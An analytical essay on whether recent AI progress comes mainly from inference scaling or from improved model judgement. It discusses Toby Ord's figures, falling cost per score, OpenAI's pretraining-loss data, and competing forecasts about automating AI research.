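In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that most of the recent improvement from reasoning models came from using more computation for each answer. His essay, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, 2025), compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base model. He plotted their scores on three tests against the number of tokens they generated. Each time the reasoning model's token count grew by the same factor, its scores rose by roughly the same amount, so equal gains in score required exponentially more tokens.

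Ord then used the line to estimate what the reasoning model would score if its answers were as short as the base model's. He attributed the difference between that estimate and the base model's score to reinforcement learning, and the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
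| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the first test, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the base model's. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research group Epoch AI had earlier compared the base model to the reasoning model with its thinking switched off, and credited about half of the improvement to training. Ord pointed out that even with thinking off, the reasoning model wrote about twice as much as the base model, so some of the gain they credited to training came from longer answers.

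Ord based a forecast on this in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025). He thought that growth in pretraining compute had stalled and that reinforcement learning used additional compute inefficiently. Companies would therefore have to rely more on inference compute for progress, and they pay for that again with every answer. He expected this to delay very capable AI.

This forecast doesn't require the model to use the extra tokens for search. A long chain of thought can contain derivation, search and text that does nothing, and a company pays the same for all of them. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord recognised that the shape of such charts is weak evidence about how a model solves problems. Repeated attempts by ordinary models produce similar lines, so he found it hard to distinguish the scaling of OpenAI's o1 from brute force, though he guessed that o1 did better.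 How the tokens are used matters more when we extend the forecast to harder problems, because the tokens needed for derivation grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while those needed for search may grow exponentially.

The percentages also depend on how one divides the credit. Longer answers helped because training had taught the model to use them. If training adds 6 points at the old length, and training plus longer answers adds 34, the other 28 points depend on both. Ord agrees that training made the longer answers useful, but his method attributes those 28 points to length alone. His figures also come from one pair of models that are now old, and he wrote that comparing successive generations of reasoning models would be more informative.

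Another reply, Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, points out that a bigger task can use more tokens without the model having become less economical. Suppose a model spends $1 on work that would cost $100 if a person did it, and $100 on work that would cost $10,000. In both cases it costs 1% as much as the person. Redwood would call a gain inference scaling only if it came from raising that percentage. Ord's tests used the same questions throughout, so his gains count as inference scaling in this sense. But the rising cost of the largest AI projects doesn't by itself show that progress is getting more expensive, because the projects have also become larger.

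### The falling price of a given score

Using 30 times as many tokens is a serious expense at constant prices, but prices have been falling fast. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, falling prices would offset a 30-fold increase in cost in about 16 months.

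OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for four hundredths of a cent. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts the price drop at roughly 725-fold. This drop was unusually steep, since the average trend would have produced about a 47-fold drop over 18 months.

The trend is some evidence against pure brute force. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in the summary of *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of a given score is falling six times as fast as the price of computing. If they are comparing exponential rates, computing gets about 1.5 times cheaper a year, which leaves an annual factor of between eight and nine that cheaper computing doesn't explain. A program that kept running the same search would get only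 1.5 times cheaper a year. Also, a model taking GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam, has no outside verifier to pick out its best attempt.

But better judgement explains only part of the rest of the fall. Companies have also found cheaper ways to run a given model, and competition may have reduced their profit margins. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500 but only 3.2-fold on the 2024 AIME. AIME problems are generally harder, so if better steps were the main cause and harder problems had more steps, we would expect the cost to have fallen faster on the AIME. Two tests are too few to reject that explanation, but the difference between them is a good reason not to apply the 13-fold figure to every kind of problem.

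If it did apply to research mathematics, a proof that cost $6.5 million in 2026 would cost about $500,000 a year later and $3,000 after three years. The $6.5 million is roughly the public price of the tokens spent on Navier–Stokes. This forecast is for repeating a result. The first solution to a harder problem could still cost more than any before it, because people tend to spend the savings on more ambitious attempts.

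### What a model knows before it searches

Pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning, teaches a model to predict the next token of a large body of text. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well the model does this on text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the model reads the first three words, its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. The pretraining loss is the average of this number over all the tokens, so lower is better.

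Each prediction takes one forward pass, so loss excludes the effects of repeated attempts and chain of thought. This makes loss a useful measure for the dispute, though predicting text isn't the same as solving problems.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own projects (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The losses in the table come from the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token.

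| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

These differences compound like the accuracy of steps in a proof. Lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a typical 100-token passage about 3.3 million times as likely, because e^(100 × 0.15) is about 3.3 million. The number of attempts a programmer needs doesn't fall by that factor, because many different programs do the same job. But the compounding means a small change in loss might have large effects on long tasks.

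In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

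The slow early years fit Ord's argument fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, so most of OpenAI's progress in between must have come from later stages of training and from reasoning. Lorica (2026) similarly notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

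In 2026, by contrast, single-pass prediction improved sharply, and models began to solve famous problems the same year. We would expect this if better judgement had made the proofs possible, but the timing alone can't establish that it did, because OpenAI also used far more agents and inference compute that year. The acceleration could have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong forum user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied a backlog of research and computing power all at once. If so, the loss may fall more slowly once the company has used up the backlog.

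There are also doubts about the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. Ord also points out that recent models train more heavily on code, which would lower their loss on code without making them better at everything else. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, partly answers these doubts. He measured the loss of models that anyone can download on web pages, code and other text, all newer than their training data, and got much the same result for each kind of text.

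Ivanov estimated how much models improve without any change in loss, using 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured capability with Epoch's index, which combines many tests into one score. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. About half of the progress (range 35% to 75%) therefore came from something other than better pretraining. That half includes the effects of longer answers and of reinforcement learning, which can improve judgement, so it isn't an estimate of how much came from search.

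The answer affects a proposal by Pachocki that companies agree not to train models below certain losses until they can understand and monitor them better. On Ivanov's figures, holding the loss fixed would at most halve the speed of progress, if closed models behave like open ones. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. A limit on loss would restrict one source of learned inference, but companies could still use more search.

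Epoch's index also showed no acceleration to match the one in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If this is right, forecasters need to track both how good a model's first guess is and how much it gains from thinking longer, because one can improve without the other.

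### How search becomes inference

As with AlphaZero, a company can run a long search once, train a model on the results, and then get similar solutions with much less computation. A forecast based on the assumption that such solutions will always need a long search leaves out this saving.

Suppose a company can make 37,600 attempts per problem. If its solver gets each step right 90% of the time, it finds a 100-step proof about once in that many attempts. If training on those proofs raises its accuracy to 95%, the same proofs take 170 attempts, and 37,600 attempts are enough for 205-step proofs. Halving the error rate again, to 2.5%, extends this to 416 steps. The number of attempts per problem stays the same, although the later attempts are longer. Search can therefore drive progress much faster than one would predict from the compute needed to search with a fixed model.

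Nothing guarantees that each round will halve the error rate, and the training may require more compute each time. In Jones's experiments with Hex, the compute needed to train a model to perfect play still grew exponentially with the size of the board. The model's new judgement must also carry over to unfamiliar problems. Otherwise, the model will be no better than before at some steps in the 205-step proofs.

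Training also needs some successes to reinforce. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would need about 10^46 attempts to find a 1,000-step proof, so it would never produce one. It has to start with shorter problems, or with parts of the proof that Lean can check separately. If the proof depends on an idea that the model never produces, easier problems help only if they teach that idea. OpenAI's model got no result on about nine in ten of its October problems, and more of the same training on them would achieve little until somebody found a way to get a first success.

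People can supply that first success. An expert like Alpöge can suggest an approach that the model would almost never have tried, and later models can be trained on the resulting proof. A stronger model can do the same for a weaker one. Amortisation therefore weakens Ord's forecast more than it weakens his measurements. Much of the 2025 improvement may have come from longer answers, but companies may not have to keep paying for them at the same rate.

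### Anything that people can test

Yudkowsky's forecast that AI will become very good at anything people can definitely test depends little on this dispute. If the methods behind the Riemann proof are mostly search, they work wherever a good test exists. If they are mostly learned inference, they should work there and also in some fields without a good test.

Yudkowsky also considers the proof of the Riemann hypothesis better evidence than earlier results, because people had named the problem in advance as a warning sign. Before, he says in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, one could ask whether AI was just solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He compares the proof to a company producing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which isn't a weapon but suggests what its production line could make next. His point about selection is good, but Alpöge chose the approach and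 guided the early work, so the proof is weaker evidence of what the methods could do without an expert.

The largest claim is that AI research is testable. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, shortened his forecast largely because of this. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that AI was at most a couple of years from matching the best human AI researchers. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027.

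Patel's argument from mathematics doesn't require models to think like great mathematicians. He accepts that models have done best where they can check their work, and he quotes Ord's view that there is very little evidence they can "ask powerful questions" or discover new fields. But they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and Patel thinks AI research needs it even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians prove theorems partly to understand something, whereas an AI company mainly wants methods that make its models better, whether or not anyone understands why they work. Persistence and a wide knowledge of existing ideas might be enough to find many of these methods. Patel's example is the transformer. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier from ideas already in circulation.

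Cindy Wu objected on X that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measurements that a system can't game. Patel (2026) answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that researchers already have several such measurements, including pretraining loss and how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. Loss is easy to compute, but Ivanov's results show that models can improve a great deal without it falling. He adds that a model that never produced the letter Z would have an infinite loss but could still be extremely capable. A system that optimised loss alone would be working on only part of the problem.

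A test with a definite result can still be expensive, and then the balance between judgement and trial and error matters. Checking an attempted lemma in Lean costs little, while testing a new training method may require a trial run on thousands of chips. If each trial costs $100,000, a system that must try 10,000 ideas to find a good one spends $1 billion, but one that is right once in 20 spends $2 million. Researchers reduce the cost by testing ideas on small models first, though some ideas that work on small models fail on large ones. So if models succeed at mathematics by making many low-cost attempts, that success may carry over poorly to AI research. If they have good judgement about which ideas to try, Patel's forecast is much more plausible.

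There is already some evidence of acceleration. Patel reports that METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the company's use of AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic reports that Claude led over 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures show that models are useful in AI research, but not how many failed experiments each success took.

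### Why the dates still differ

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In the podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a 10–20% chance that AI research would rapidly accelerate itself over the next three years and produce extreme superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, put the chance above 50%.

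Their main disagreement is about a software-only singularity, in which AI systems keep improving one another with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Erdil doubts there is enough evidence to expect this loop to produce many large improvements before stalling. Whether it does depends on whether better models find further improvements faster than those improvements get harder to find. A model with excellent judgement could run out of easy ideas, and a model that searches crudely might find many if it can test them quickly. Even a complete account of how models solve problems would therefore not fully settle the disagreement.

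Erdil also expects substantial progress soon, despite his later date. He expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online store with a very wide selection, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. Someone can think that models reason well and still expect full automation to take until 2040.

Forecasters also have to decide whether progress will keep accelerating. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on Epoch's index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. Many people attribute the second acceleration to AI helping with research, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply scaled up reinforcement learning later. If so, and if gw is right about OpenAI's loss,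 both were one-off changes, and we should expect progress to continue at the faster pace rather than keep accelerating. METR, which had access to Anthropic, reached a conclusion about the company that is evidence against this. Pachocki thinks a similar avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, according to overfeed.news.

Past forecasts are a reason for caution about all of these dates. As recently as July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus projected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for the 2040s, and Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated about 2050. Professional forecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Someone who thought models relied on brute force had good reason to expect a long wait, because the hypothesis had resisted so much effort. The early proof counts against that forecast,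 though less strongly than it would if Claude had worked alone.

People may now be overcorrecting. Within a week of the proof, a prediction market's estimate of the chance that P versus NP would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mowshowitz called the rise an overreaction, though he thought the earlier figure had been too low.

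### Work without a verifier

The two accounts disagree most about work that machines can't check. Williams suggests that the intelligence behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Patel makes a similar point from experience, saying that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's work.

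On the other side, Patel notes that developers first built reasoning models to solve school mathematics and simple coding problems, and that people now find them useful in many fields, as one would expect if the training had improved general judgement. But companies have since trained their models on many other kinds of work, so current usefulness is a poor measure of how much carried over from mathematics.

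Ord's figures have the same weakness. Reinforcement learning improved Claude's score at equal length more on science questions than on either mathematics test. This is weak evidence of transfer from mathematics and code, because Anthropic may also have trained the model on science problems, which Kaplan mentions as something models learn to solve at this stage. OpenAI's October proofs are somewhat better evidence, because few of them needed repair even though many had no complete Lean version at first. But even without a strict verifier, mathematics has much clearer standards than wedding planning.

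Researchers could test transfer more directly by giving one copy of a model extra reinforcement learning on mathematics and code alone. Experts would then compare its wedding plans or legal advice with those from a copy without that training, without knowing which was which. If the trained copy did better when each gave a single answer of the same length, its judgement would have improved outside mathematics and code. If it did better only when an expert picked the best of 100 answers, the training would mainly have made its search more productive, and someone would still have to check the answers.

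Patel's forecast could still be right after a poor result on such a test. He expects today's models to discover better ways of training, not to become good editors through practice at mathematics. Those methods would then produce models that learn other kinds of work more easily. His precedent is the transformer, which researchers designed for translation but which turned out to work for images and much else. On this view, the models' skill can stay confined to testable work as long as the training methods they discover are general.
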